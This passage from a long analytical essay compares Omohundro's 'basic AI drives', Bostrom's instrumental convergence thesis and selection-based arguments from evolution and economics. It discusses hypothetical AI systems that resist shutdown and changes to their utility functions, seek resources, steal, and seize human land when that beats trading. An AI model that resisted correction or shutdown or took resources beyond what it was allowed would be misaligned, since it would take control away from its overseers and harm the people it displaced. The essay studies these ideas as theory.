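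Benson-Tilsen and Soares consider a region that an agent doesn't care about and is getting nothing from. They prove that adding a "cheap lunch" there, meaning a plan that extracts resources, never lowers the agent's utility if the plan needs only resources the agent isn't using elsewhere. The agent prefers the cheap lunch only if the new resources also let it do something better in another region. Humans may live in the region it exploits, but in this model they are part of the region's state and have no strategy of their own.

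### Goals that need few resources

A robot whose only goal is to win one game of chess has much less use for resources. More computing power might raise its chance of winning from 99.9% to 99.99%, but even a small drawback would outweigh that gain of 0.09 percentage points. Once the robot has won, more resources add nothing. At the Summit, Omohundro accepted that designers could give systems goals with built-in limits on resource use, though he expected the systems to face pressure to acquire more anyway.

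That expectation is more plausible for some limits than for others. In 2012 Omohundro imagined designers who try to stop the chess robot from robbing people at cash machines by giving low utility to being within ten feet of one. The robot still wants money, so it robs people from farther away or hires someone else to do it. The expectation is more plausible for a robot that wants only one win, because it has little desire for money to begin with.

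Monotonicity also fails if the agent's goal concerns its own holdings, for example if it wants to own nothing. Omohundro classed agents that want to use up their resources as "perverse" and set them aside as irrelevant to practical technology. This is a reasonable forecast of what engineers will build, but the derivation then relies on a judgement about which goals are likely.

### Haste, theft and protection

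In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro argues that an agent should acquire resources quickly because it can use them for longer and because it can prevent others from using them. Only the second reason requires competitors. Suppose an asteroid would let the chess robot win 10 more games a year for 100 years. With no competitors, the robot loses 10 games by waiting a year to claim it. If there is also a 20% chance that a rival claims the asteroid during that year, waiting gives the robot an expected 0.8 × 990 = 792 games instead of 1,000, a loss of 208. Omohundro also argues for exploring space because most resources are there and because the first to reach a region can keep others out. Again, only the second reason requires competitors.

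An agent can steal only if someone else owns the resource, but that owner need not be a competitor. Omohundro lists trade, manipulation, theft, domination and murder as ways for an agent to get what others have. In his Foresight talk of November 2007, he said that a system will consider theft and fraud great ways to acquire resources unless its designers build in property rights. He also said that even agents with no moral sense will behave properly if society reliably punishes them by more than they hope to gain. If an agent can steal 100 units and keep them even when caught, and society catches three thieves in ten, the fine must exceed 333 units to make theft unprofitable. The deterrent fails if the agent is strong enough to avoid paying the fine.

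Protection, too, only partly depends on competitors. The risk of fire and lightning is enough reason for an agent to strengthen its hardware and keep copies of its data in several places. If two sites each have an independent 10% chance of being destroyed in a given year, the chance of losing both that year is 1%. Computer security and detecting deception are useful only if other agents might attack or lie.

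Whether the robot makes copies of itself for more than insurance depends on whose chess it values. Omohundro pointed out in 2012 that a chess robot might value only games played by the original program on the original hardware, or also those played by its copies, or good chess played by any system. With the broadest goal, the robot would sacrifice itself for another system if it were convinced that the other system was equally committed to chess and would use the robot's resources better. It would rarely be convinced, because it is more certain of its own commitment than of any other system's.

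### The stable band

Competitors also weaken the monotonicity step, because they may react to an agent's surplus even if the agent leaves it unused. A weak agent with a large visible store of energy is a more attractive target than one with none, so it may be better off without the store. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, give a related example about abilities. If others know that an artificial general intelligence (AGI) could change its utility function to make itself hate lying, they will distrust it if it doesn't, and it may be worse off than if it had never had the option.

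Omohundro argued in 2012 that an agent with a large enough advantage in resources can take over another, but that within a "stable band" of relative strengths neither can take over the other. Suppose a takeover requires three times the victim's resources. Two agents that start out equal are then safe from each other, but if one grows 10% faster each year, it will pass the threshold after 12 years. This gives the other agent a reason to grow that doesn't depend on how many resources its goal requires, so even the robot that wants to win only one game may need an army if the game is 20 years away.

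*Creating a Cooperative Future* (Omohundro, 2009) describes how conflict uses up resources on both sides. Each agent makes its structure and movements so complex that the other must use resources to observe and model it. Omohundro calls this "Mutually Assured Distraction". It can protect the weaker agent because setting a hard problem may take far less effort than solving it, assuming that P ≠ NP, an unproved conjecture in computer science. Both sides would then save resources by agreeing to leave each other alone.

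He also proposes energy encryption as a defence for a weaker agent. The agent scrambles free energy, such as starlight, so that it can be used only with a key the agent holds. If a stronger agent attacks, the owner destroys the key and the energy becomes useless. Suppose the store contains 100 units and an attack uses up 20. Without encryption the attacker gains 80, but with encryption it loses 20, so it does better to buy the energy for any price below 100. This makes it safer for a weak agent to hold surplus energy, but an attacker that wants its matter or space, or wants to stop a future rival from growing, can still gain by attacking.

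### Costly conflict and trade

One objection to the resource drives is that rational agents will avoid conflict because it is wasteful. Suppose two agents both want the same 100 units, fighting would use up 30 units on each side, and the stronger has an 80% chance of winning everything. Fighting is worth 80 − 30 = 50 units to the stronger agent and 20 − 30 = −10 to the weaker. Both prefer any peaceful division that gives the stronger agent more than 50 units, including one that gives it 95. Avoiding waste is a good reason for peace, but the stronger agent can still get most of what they both want by threatening to fight.

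Benson-Tilsen and Soares report Hall's argument that powerful AI systems would behave ethically to benefit from trade and comparative advantage. They answer that in their model, an agent trades only as long as it gains more that way than by taking the resources by force or other means. Suppose an AI earns 40 units a year by trading with a human town. If it could spend 50 units to seize the town's land and then earn 60 a year there, it would be ahead after three years. If it could earn only 30 a year without the townspeople, it would keep trading. Hall's argument therefore works as long as people can do something with their resources that the AI couldn't do better by controlling those resources itself.

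Omohundro also lists trade as a way to acquire resources. An AI that buys all its electricity still has a resource drive, so the prospect of trade is a stronger argument against expecting theft than against expecting acquisition.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares also mention Tipler, who argues that resources are so abundant that powerful agents will leave humanity alone. Abundance does lower the value of any one region, because an agent with a thousand stars gains little from one more planet. But such an agent may also need very few resources to take the planet, and it will leave the planet alone only if taking it would use more resources than it would gain, or if its goal gives it some other reason to.

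### Goals that change under pressure

Omohundro usually expects an agent to guard its utility function, but he allows exceptions when the agent is in a weak position. A system that has become very poor might accept payment to adopt the goal of promoting a marketer's products. A defeated military system will prefer losing some of its original goals to being completely destroyed, and a criminal system may accept law-abiding goals to avoid imprisonment.

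The agent evaluates each offer to change its goal by the goal it already has. If a defeated chess robot refuses to change, its conqueror destroys it and it wins no more games. Accepting a new goal that leaves 30% of its time for chess may let it win 300 of the 1,000 games it had hoped for, so it accepts. Likewise, a robot that can afford electricity for only 20 games would agree to spend half its time advertising if the sponsor paid for enough electricity to win 500.

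These are optimality arguments, since each agent chooses the change and none has to die. But the effect on the goals resembles selection. Rich and victorious agents can put their goals into other agents, so goals that help agents become rich or victorious spread.

Miller and colleagues argue that an AGI far stronger than everyone else has no reason to change its goals for the sake of others, while one with a few powerful neighbours will make some changes. They call an environment hyper-competitive when many AGIs with the same technology compete for the resources they need to survive, even a slight disadvantage is fatal, and the AGIs do not coordinate to limit the competition. In such an environment, Miller and colleagues expect each AGI to give up almost all of its original goal.

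In a model by Miller and colleagues, random pairs of AGIs meet every day in a game with a prisoner's dilemma component, in which each gains by cheating although both would do better by cooperating. They can reliably cooperate only by showing each other utility functions that commit them to it. Each AGI devotes a share p of its utility function to influencing others in such ways, which leaves 1 − p for its other goals. AGIs with a higher p obtain more resources. If many are struggling to survive, competition pushes p toward one, and they may all end up with nearly the same utility function. Miller and colleagues compare this to perfect competition in economics, where rivalry eliminates profits.

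Reasoning from optimality and reasoning from selection lead to different conclusions about how far this process goes. An AGI that wants paperclips will agree to raise p only if it expects more paperclips as a result. It won't choose p = 1, which would leave a successor with no interest in making them, so Miller and colleagues think the weight on the original goal would likely never fall to zero. But they also assume that even a slight disadvantage is fatal, which means an AGI that keeps 1% of its original goal will die if this puts it slightly behind a rival that keeps none. Selection could therefore eliminate the last of the original goal even though no AGI would choose to give it up.

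A series of voluntary goal changes can also leave an AGI opposed to its original goal. Miller and colleagues imagine a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser that form an alliance and agree to value both products equally. A third AGI, which loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, then threatens war unless they adopt its goals. They surrender because the extra thumbtacks make it worthwhile under their shared goal, and the former paperclip maximiser ends up opposed to paperclips. It could have protected itself by accepting only later changes that its original goal also favoured, but allies would then have trusted it less.

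Convergence may also fail. If aggressive AGIs do well against passive ones but badly against each other, a mixture can persist. AGIs might also agree on a maximum for p, though each would be tempted to exceed it in ways that only a particular ally could see. If they do converge, they will all still seek resources, but will use them mostly to survive and little for their original goals.

### The drives by strand

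Most of the competitors in Omohundro's account belong to the optimality strand, because they are part of the situation an agent reasons about. For example, an agent might choose to hurry because it expects a rival. Selection would instead make agents that hurry more common by eliminating slower ones, whether or not any agent had thought about rivals. The table therefore separates the effects of rivals on an agent's reasoning from the effects of selection.

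| Drive | Reasoning by a lone agent | Reasoning about rivals | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resource acquisition | More resources help with most goals, until the cost exceeds the gain | Reasons to hurry, to take from others and to keep up in strength | Spreads types that turn resources into successors |
| Self-protection | Prevents losses from accidents | Adds security and deterrence | Spreads types that survive long enough to multiply |
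| Protecting the utility function | A different goal would lead to worse results by the present one | Prevents tampering, but can justify a change of goal | Spreads goals that help their holders multiply |
| Replication and dispersal | Insures against damage and may add to the work done | Makes the agent harder to destroy | Spreads types that copy themselves more |
| Efficiency | Gets more utility from the same resources | Frees resources for competition | Spreads types that leave more successors per unit of resource |
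| Self-improvement and rationality | Makes later actions more effective | Removes flaws that others could exploit | Removes flaws that already reduce the number of successors |
| Creativity | Finds new sources of utility | Finds new tactics and defences | Spreads inventions that help their users multiply |

Omohundro sometimes treats the first and last columns as if they gave the same explanation. In 2012 he called the evolutionary precept "survive and replicate" an expression of two fundamental rational drives. He noted that even simple insects avoid predators expertly, although their actions are preprogrammed, and he counted fighting, fleeing, feeding and reproduction among the basic drives. This reverses the usual explanation, which is that an insect flees because its ancestors that fled left more offspring, whether or not it has a goal that fleeing serves.

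Survival and replication also have different roles in the two explanations. A rational agent treats both as means and will give up either one if this serves its goal better. In natural selection, survival matters only insofar as it leads to more copies. Pacific salmon die after spawning, which is easier to explain by selection for putting everything into one large batch of eggs than by a basic drive to survive. A chess robot that valued good chess by anyone might give its resources to an unrelated machine that played better. Selection would tend to eliminate robots that did this regularly, however much good chess resulted.

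A weaker version of Omohundro's remark is easier to defend. Pursuing a goal and leaving offspring both require resources, so rational choice and natural selection can each produce agents that gather and guard resources. This would explain why an insect and a chess robot behave similarly without attributing the insect's behaviour to rationality.

### Competition among designers

At the Summit, Omohundro compared AIs that seek resources to American corporations, which have a mandate to maximise profit. He mentioned the documentary *The Corporation*, which applies psychiatric criteria to companies and concludes that many behave like sociopaths. The comparison doesn't separate rational-agent reasoning from evolutionary reasoning, because a company may seek profit either because its managers reason that its mandate requires this or because companies that sought profit less aggressively went bankrupt.

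Competition has a clearer role in the 2014 paper, where Omohundro starts from the military and economic pressure on designers to build approximately rational systems. In *Autonomous systems are imminent*, Omohundro (2013) attributes this pressure mainly to the need for speed. A system that waits for a human decision can act only as fast as the human. Milliseconds matter in high-frequency trading, and a missile defence system such as Israel's Iron Dome may save lives by reacting sooner. He cites a 2010 US Air Force report predicting that humans will be the weakest link in a wide range of systems by 2030. Slides from Self-Aware Systems (2014) quote the Air Force on the advantage of autonomy over "adversaries who are limited to human planning and decision speeds".

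In this argument, armies and companies compete on speed, but a fast system need not have any drives. An interceptor that follows a fixed rule can react within milliseconds without representing its own shutdown as a loss. The argument therefore depends on designers having a motive to build systems that weigh outcomes. That motive may be strong where conditions change too much for fixed rules. Designers also have a motive to prevent the drives, because a trading program that resists its owner is a bad product. Competition might weaken this motive if careful design takes time and rivals don't wait. Competition explains why people build rational systems, but explaining why those systems seek resources still requires the single-agent derivation.

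Omohundro comes closer to a selection argument when he discusses copying. He describes a proposal for software agents that run web businesses, such as renting out storage space. The agents would receive payment in bitcoin and hire people online for tasks they can't do themselves. A designer can cheaply copy a profitable agent to make more money. If designers produce different versions and copy the more profitable ones more often, all three conditions for selection hold.

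This process favours agents that make money for their owners, which is different from favouring agents that keep resources for themselves. As long as owners decide what to copy, an agent that spent its earnings on protecting itself would be less profitable and would leave fewer copies. If agents could pay to copy themselves, those that kept their earnings could leave more copies.

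## Evolution and markets treated as rational designers

In slides from 2011 and a book chapter from 2012, Omohundro used one formula to describe both natural selection and an owner copying the most profitable of several software agents. In the formula, a perfectly rational "shaper" picks the best system available under given limits. This treats natural selection as a kind of optimisation, even though nobody chooses which designs become more common. Economists had used similar reasoning since the 1950s to defend the assumption that firms and investors are rational, and they have identified conditions under which it holds.

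### Rationally-shaped systems

Omohundro introduced the formula because perfect rationality requires too much computation. An agent that chooses by expected utility has to consider every possible sequence of actions and resulting sensations. With S possible sensations, A possible actions and N time steps, a straightforward calculation takes on the order of N × S^N × A^N operations, or about 2 × 10⁴¹ for ten sensations, ten actions and 20 time steps. Real systems must therefore fall short of the ideal, but Omohundro argues that they do not do so arbitrarily, because something shaped them for a purpose.

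In his model the limited system is a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states. One rule sets its next state from its present state and its latest sensation, and another sets its action from its state. The shaper chooses the machine M* as follows:

M* = argmax Σ U(S₁, …, S_N) × P(S₁, …, S_N | A₁, …, A_N), over all machines M in C

- C is the class of machines available, such as all those within a certain memory size.
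- S₁ to S_N are the sensations that the machine receives at steps 1 to N.
- A₁ to A_N are the actions that machine M takes at those steps.
- P is the shaper's probability for a sequence of sensations, given those actions.
- U is the value that the shaper assigns to that sequence.
- Σ adds up the results for all possible sequences, and argmax picks the machine with the highest total.

The machine need not contain U or P, because its shaper has already used them to weigh the outcomes. In Omohundro's simplest example, a machine on a line can move left or right, with food at the left end and an electric shock at the right. The best machine always moves left. It needs no senses or memory, and it does as well as a fully rational agent would.

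More computation is useful in harder environments, and Omohundro arranges the resulting designs in a sequence. Stimulus-response systems, which look up an action for each sensation, come after constant-action systems. Simple learning systems can handle facts the shaper didn't know, such as which of two levers pays out more often. Deliberative systems build models of their environment and reason about them. With still more computing power, a system benefits from reasoning about its own reasoning, then from redesigning itself completely, and finally from carrying out the full expected-utility calculation.

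The value that a shaper, such as evolution, can get from a system rises with the system's computing resources, but usually more and more slowly. In 2012 Omohundro inferred that a shaper with several systems should make each one more intelligent only until the gain no longer justifies the resources. He used this to explain why animals of very different intelligence coexist. He suggested that in a simple enough niche, an insect's small brain may provide more value for the resources it uses than a mammal's large one.

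### Five shapers in one formula

The 2011 slides list five kinds of shaper. Evolution shapes organisms to survive and replicate, economies shape corporations to make a profit, parents raise children to fit into society, researchers design AI systems to be beneficial, and self-improving AIs redesign themselves to serve their own goals. The same formula applies to all five, with only U, P and C changing. For evolution, U would be something like the number of descendants.

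The explanation of insects and mammals, for example, leaves out the fact that nobody divides resources between the two. An insect species persists if its members leave enough offspring to replace themselves. Whether mammals would make better use of the same matter and energy matters only if mammals compete for them.

In an earlier set of slides, Omohundro gave selection a separate role. After the theorem about exploitable agents, he wrote "Competition pushes systems toward economic rationality". He also described a process that needs a source of diversity, a selection mechanism and an updating mechanism, and gave mutation, natural selection and differential reproduction as an example. But he put this process under the heading "Approximate Rational Behavior", so he was already treating evolution as an imperfect form of rational choice.

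Omohundro goes further in a companion set of 2011 slides, where he states as theorems that rational systems will resist shutdown, resist changes to their utility functions and seek more resources. He assumes that the mind is separate from its environment, that utility depends on the environment, that actions are effective but costly, and that self-modification is also costly. None of these assumptions concerns rivals, offspring or a population. In the 2012 chapter, he still called the exploitation of irrationality the mechanism by which rationality evolves in living things, so selection remained part of his account of how rational agents arise.

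By the following year, designers had taken over that role as well. In *Autonomous systems will be approximately rational*, Omohundro (2013) makes an argument that doesn't involve evolution, using the example of designing Israel's Iron Dome missile defence. Each interception uses two $50,000 missiles, while the incoming missile may have cost a few hundred dollars and may be about to land in an empty field. The control system must weigh the expected harm against the cost of interception. Because lives are at stake, its designers will want it to do this consistently, and therefore to maximise an expected utility.

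The argument from natural selection therefore begins to lose its separate role with rationally-shaped systems, though it doesn't disappear. Once U and argmax replace selection, one can describe evolution as a source of rational behaviour without asking which variants exist, what their offspring inherit or how many offspring they leave.

The substitution also makes it less clear whose drives the argument predicts. According to the 2011 slides, rationally-shaped systems have the same drives as fully rational ones. In 2012 Omohundro wrote that the drives apply to limited systems "almost as strongly", and in 2013 he claimed the full set only for sufficiently powerful systems, adding that weaker ones will be driven to gain resources until they can act on their motivations. The formula doesn't imply any of this without further assumptions, because M* serves the shaper's utility. The machine that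 always moves left has no tendency to protect itself or gather anything. If an engineer values a working off switch enough, the best machine lets people switch it off.

### Where natural selection departs from the formula

The formula does describe the outcome of natural selection in one kind of case. The type with the highest growth rate will take over if offspring always resemble their parents, the environment stays the same, the population is very large, and the number of successors a type leaves doesn't depend on which other types are present. A designer choosing among the existing types to maximise growth would have picked the same one.

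Evolution lacks a rational designer's foresight. A designer can assign probabilities to events that have never happened, whereas selection depends only on the offspring that organisms have actually left. Suppose organisms of one type leave 1.0 offspring each on average. One mutation lowers this to 0.9, but a second mutation added to the first raises it to 1.3. A designer would make both changes together. Under selection, the organisms with only the first mutation dwindle, and the second mutation has to occur before they die out.

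In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, the economist Armen Alchian (1950) describes the same difficulty for firms that proceed by trial and error. He compares such a firm to a nearsighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks. The grasshopper can crawl to the top of one rock, but it might have to go down for a while to reach the top of the mound. Omohundro also acknowledges in his earlier slides that evolution doesn't look ahead, but he adds that animals capable of deliberation do, for example when they choose mates.

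The formula also assumes a single machine in an environment with fixed probabilities, whereas in a population the other members are part of the environment and change as selection proceeds. Suppose organisms meet in random pairs. A cooperator leaves three successors if it meets another cooperator and none if it meets a cheat. A cheat leaves five if it meets a cooperator and one if it meets another cheat. In any mixture the cheats leave more successors on average, so they take over, and the average number of successors falls from three when all cooperate to one when all cheat. A designer trying to maximize offspring would have filled the population with cooperators.

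In *On the Evolution of Optimizing Behavior*, Dekel and Scotchmer consider optimisers who inherit the rule of choosing the best reply to the previous round's population. They find that these optimisers need not drive out players who simply inherit a strategy.

Chance can also keep agents going when they have no merit. Alchian takes an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair plays until the winner of the first toss is level again with the other player. After ten years about a hundred pairs would still be playing, and if they left the game to their heirs, about a dozen would remain after a thousand years. A company's long life is therefore weak evidence of good design unless we know how many companies started out and what risks they took.

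The formula also allows only one utility function, but several groups or processes may shape an AI system. Suppose engineers prefer a design that defers to its users and earns 10 units a year, but customers prefer one that earns 12. If companies expand by reinvesting their earnings, the more profitable design will spread despite the engineers' preference. The two groups' preferences could be weighted and combined into a single U, but the right weights depend on how much influence each group has, which can only be determined by studying the actual process. The same conflict occurs within organisms. Selection among cells favours those that divide fastest, including cancer cells, while selection among animals favours bodies that suppress cancer.

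### Fitness and utility in a series of bets

Utility and fitness are different quantities. A lone agent can have a utility function, whereas fitness measures how many successors one type leaves compared with others, whether or not any agent values having successors. When Omohundro puts evolution in the role of designer, he treats fitness as if it were somebody's utility.

A series of bets shows the difference. Suppose an agent can stake any part of its wealth on an even-money bet that it wins 60% of the time. Each unit staked earns 0.2 units on average, so an agent that maximises expected wealth stakes everything in every round. Its chance of surviving 20 rounds is 0.6²⁰, or about 0.00004. Its expected wealth is still about 38 times what it started with, because surviving would multiply its wealth by more than a million.

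Another agent maximises the expected logarithm of its wealth. On a logarithmic scale every doubling counts as an equal gain, and losing everything is infinitely bad. If the agent stakes a fraction f of its wealth, the logarithm changes in each round by an average of

g(f) = 0.6 × ln(1 + f) + 0.4 × ln(1 − f)

g is highest, at about 0.020, when f is 0.2. The wealth of an agent that always stakes 20% of it therefore grows by about 2% a round in the long run. Gamblers and economists call this policy the Kelly rule. The table compares it with other stakes for agents that start with 1 unit.

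| Stake | Mean wealth after 20 rounds | Median wealth after 20 rounds | Long-run growth per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.49 | 1.35 | 1.5% |
| 20% | 2.19 | 1.50 | 2.0% |
| 40% | 4.66 | 0.95 | −0.2% |
| 100% | 38.3 | 0 | Ruin |

The gap widens with more rounds. Blume (2011), in *Wealth Dynamics in Competitive Markets*, considers 50 rounds of a bet with a two-in-three chance of winning. An agent that stakes everything each time has an expected final wealth of 1.77 million times its starting wealth, but less than a two-in-a-billion chance of having anything left. An agent that stakes a third of its wealth each time typically ends up with about 17 times its starting wealth.

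Both agents have the correct probability, rank gambles consistently, and refuse Dutch bets, which would guarantee a loss. The agent that stakes everything isn't making a mistake by its own standards, because it prefers one chance in 27,000 of a million units to a modest gain it can count on. If it could rewrite its own code, it would have no reason to change this preference. But if many agents of both kinds bet on the same events, the first loss ruins every agent that staked everything, and only the cautious ones remain. Selection can therefore eliminate agents with one set of values even when both sets are consistent with rationality.

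Which values survive depends on how the risks are spread. Suppose instead that each unit of wealth is a separate organism, that the organisms' bets are independent, and that a winner leaves two successors. If a reckless type stakes all 100 of its members, about 60 win and 40 die, which leaves about 120. A type that stakes only 20 of its 100 members grows to about 104. After 20 rounds, the reckless type averages about 3,800 members and the other about 220. In a large population the actual numbers stay close to these averages, so the reckless type takes over.

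A shaper who wanted to maximise the expected number of descendants would stake everything, whether the risks were independent or shared. Selection favours this when the risks are independent, but when everyone bets on the same events, it leads to extinction. Giving evolution a logarithmic utility function can make the formula fit shared risks, but the reason for choosing that function comes from studying how populations grow, not from the theory of rational choice.

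### Whether markets favour rational agents

Standard economic models assume that firms maximise profits and that investors maximise expected utility with correct beliefs. One defence of these assumptions is that competition eliminates everyone who behaves differently.

Alchian made a weaker claim. He argued that "maximise profits" is not a usable instruction under uncertainty, because the plan with the higher average profit may also carry the greater risk of a large loss. A firm survives by making a profit, whether through reasoning, imitation or luck, and it only has to do better than its actual competitors. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has petrol stations. An economist who knows where the petrol is can predict which road will still have traffic, although no traveller planned for it. Selection can thus make behaviour predictable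 without making anyone rational, but it can only favour the best of the actions people have tried.

Milton Friedman drew a stronger conclusion in 1953, in a passage that Blume quotes. He argued that businesses prosper and expand when their behaviour happens to match rational, informed maximisation, and otherwise lose resources. Economists may therefore accept profit maximisation largely because it summarises the conditions for survival. Omohundro's claim that the economy "shapes" corporations to maximise profit rests on much the same idea. According to *One analogy can hide another* (2009), a study of the origins of Alchian's article, evolutionary economists hail the article as a revival of their approach, while mainstream economists value it as a defence of maximisation.

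Friedman's argument needs a mechanism, and Winter (1964), in *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm*, looked for one in retained earnings. In their survey *Market Competition and Selection*, Blume and Easley (2007) summarise the argument that profit maximisers eventually dominate because their retained earnings grow fastest. Sidney Winter and Richard Nelson later built a model with this result, but they held prices fixed and gave all firms the same technology, which guarantees that one type of firm is always the fittest.

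Prices in a real economy change as some firms grow and others shrink, and a profitable rule may stop being profitable. Blume and Easley showed in 2002 that only profit maximisers persist if such an economy settles into a steady state. But it may never settle, and inefficient firms can then drive out efficient ones.

The survey also describes a 1999 result by Dutta and Radner that resembles the betting example. A firm that maximises the expected value of its dividends keeps up to a certain amount in reserve and pays out the rest, so a long enough run of losses will bankrupt it. A different policy gives a firm the best chance of surviving, so the market doesn't select for firms that maximise expected profits.

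Results about investors depend heavily on what the model lets them choose. In a 1992 model, Blume and Easley found that the market favours the trading rule with the highest expected growth in its share of wealth. If all traders save at the same rate, those who maximise the expected logarithm of next period's wealth eventually own everything. Other traders may be rational and still lose their wealth to traders whose rules are irrational. Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, adds that if nobody follows the logarithmic rule, the most prosperous traders need not be the ones who predict best.

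In Sandroni's own model, traders decide how much to save, and the results are more favourable to rationality. If traders are equally patient and some of them have correct expectations, all who survive have correct expectations. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, extended this to every Pareto-optimal allocation, where nobody can gain unless someone else loses. These include the equilibria of complete markets, in which people can trade claims on every possible future event. Each trader gives up consumption in futures he considers impossible for more in futures he expects, so over time the trader whose beliefs are correct ends up with the consumption in the future that actually happens.

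The surviving traders need not be the best informed, however, if some are more patient than others. For events that repeat with fixed probabilities, Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*, combine patience and accuracy in a survival index:

s = ln β − Σ p × ln(p / q)

Here β is the trader's discount factor, the weight he gives to consumption one period later. The sum runs over the possible outcomes, where p is an outcome's true probability and q is the probability the trader assigns to it. The sum is zero if his beliefs are correct and grows as they get worse. Any trader whose index is below the highest in the market vanishes.

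Suppose an event has a 60% chance of happening in each period. One trader knows this and has a discount factor of 0.95, which gives an index of −0.051. A second trader believes the chance is 50% but has a discount factor of 0.98, which gives an index of −0.020 − 0.020 = −0.040. The second trader has the higher index and survives despite the mistaken belief, while the first loses everything.

Attitudes to risk matter in the betting example but do not appear in the index, because the two rest on different assumptions. The market models assume that the value of a little more consumption grows without limit as a trader's consumption approaches zero. This rules out the agent that stakes everything, since that agent values each unit equally. The betting example also keeps the odds fixed, whereas prices in these markets respond to what the traders buy.

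In incomplete markets, even a trader with correct beliefs and ordinary patience can disappear. Blume and Easley (2010), in *Heterogeneity, Selection, and Wealth Dynamics*, describe a case in which irrational optimists push up asset prices. This makes saving less worthwhile, so rational traders consume more now. That is the best choice by their own preferences, but their low savings eventually eliminate them from the market. Blume and Easley also report that selection for correct beliefs can fail when total consumption grows too quickly or when patience and beliefs are correlated.

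Markets come closest to Omohundro's rational shaper in how they process beliefs. In an example from *The Market Organism*, traders have logarithmic utility and equal patience, and the price of a claim that pays 1 unit if an event occurs is the wealth-weighted average of their beliefs. Suppose two equally rich traders give the event a 60% and a 30% chance, so the claim costs 0.45. If the event occurs, the first trader's share of the wealth rises from 1/2 to 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.45 = 2/3, and the next such claim costs 0.50. A statistician who began with equal confidence in the two forecasts and updated by Bayes' rule would get the same numbers.

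In this example, the market has something equivalent to the shaper's P, though it draws only on the traders' beliefs. If neither trader is right, the price converges to the belief that is closer to the truth. The market has nothing equivalent to U, because it only moves wealth from some traders to others and doesn't rank outcomes as better or worse.

This movement of wealth also favours some preferences over others. A trader with logarithmic utility and a discount factor of 0.5 consumes half his wealth each period, while one with a discount factor of 0.99 consumes 1%. Both are rational by Omohundro's definition. If their beliefs are equally accurate and markets are complete, only the patient trader survives. Wealth therefore accumulates with traders who save most of it, even if none of them values it as a means of surviving the competition.

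## Instrumental convergence stated without selection

Omohundro used rivals, natural selection and designers to explain where rational agents come from, but Bostrom starts with an agent that already reasons well. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and asks what an agent with far more of this skill than any human would do. His answer does not depend on where the skill came from, so he does not need competition to explain how agents become rational.

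### Bostrom's two theses

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal the agent has for its own sake. A very capable machine might want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Knowing that an AI is intelligent therefore doesn't tell us what it wants, so Bostrom looks for other ways to predict its behaviour. If its designers were competent, it will pursue the goal they gave it. If they made it by copying a human brain, it may have inherited human motives. If neither applies, we can ask which means would serve a wide range of goals. Bostrom does not consider the prediction that the AIs left after a long competition will have the traits that helped them last.

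In his instrumental convergence thesis, Bostrom claims that some instrumental goals are convergent, meaning that attaining them "would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" for many final goals and in many situations. He gives five examples and infers that many intelligent agents will probably pursue such goals. "Many" here refers to possible agents with different goals, considered one at a time, so the thesis would make sense even if only one of them ever existed.

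| Instrumental goal | Why it helps with many final goals | Exceptions Bostrom allows |
|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | An agent that still exists can keep working for its goal | Software with exact copies may not need any particular body or machine |
| Goal-content integrity | An agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them later | Others can read its goals and respond to them; it has goals about its own goals; a rarely used part of its goals takes up too much storage |
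| Cognitive enhancement | Better reasoning leads to better decisions | Good advice is available; learning costs too much; the agent wants to stay ignorant of something |
| Technological perfection | Better methods get more out of the same inputs | Development costs more than it returns; the technology could threaten the agent's own stability |
| Resource acquisition | Almost any physical project needs resources | The agent has no cheap way to get or use more; rivals already hold them |

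In discussing cognitive enhancement, Bostrom questions Omohundro's link between exploitation and rationality. He accepts that a clever bookmaker can take money from an agent with inconsistent probabilities, but an agent that expects to meet no such bookmaker, or that has a policy of never betting, loses little by being inconsistent and saves some effort. He adds that an agent may even prefer less knowledge and intelligence if they take too many resources. His example is the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, fixes itself there and digests part of its own brain. Omohundro derived the drives from an agent that had removed its inconsistencies, whereas Bostrom needs to assume only an agent that is good at noticing what would help it.

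Bostrom also avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an urge that willpower can sometimes resist. Filing a tax return is an instrumental goal for most people, since it prevents trouble that would interfere with their other goals, but people don't normally call it a drive. He still calls Omohundro's papers pioneering and says the underlying idea is the same.

### Evolved aliens and artificial minds

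Bostrom's paper does use evolution to explain final goals. He assumes that an intelligent alien would have evolved, so it would not be very surprising if it cared about food, air, injury, predators and its young. If its species were social, it might also resent free riders and worry about its reputation. An artificial mind need not care about any of these things for their own sake. Bostrom thinks it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal, such as counting sand, than one with humanlike values.

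The alien may avoid injury because its ancestors that did so had more offspring, while the sand counter may avoid it because a broken machine can't count sand. The sand counter would accept its own destruction if that led to more sand being counted. Bostrom draws this contrast under the heading "Avoiding anthropomorphism", and it gives him a reason to keep natural selection out of his explanation of what AIs will do. If self-preservation required an evolutionary past, a machine built in a laboratory would not try to preserve itself.

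### One agent or many

Bostrom argues that even a superintelligence with no competitors could have reason to keep acquiring resources. People often accumulate wealth for social reasons, such as status, friends and influence, but he rejects the suggestion that a superintelligence without such reasons would stop at a modest level, perhaps with enough computers to run its own mind and a virtual world. With mature technology, an agent could turn matter and energy to almost any purpose. It could get more of both, using few resources, by launching von Neumann probes, which are spacecraft that build copies of themselves from the material they find. Even an agent that cared only about its home planet could use distant matter to build defences and computers to plan better for it.

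Bostrom extends this to goals that seem easy to satisfy. An agent that wants 32 paperclips can use extra resources to check that it really has 32, and then check again. Each check adds less certainty than the one before, but the agent has no other goal to use the resources for. The same reasoning would apply to a chess robot that wants to win a single game, though only if it can get further resources with almost no sacrifice. If they do require a sacrifice, the agent stops checking when another check is worth less than what it would give up.

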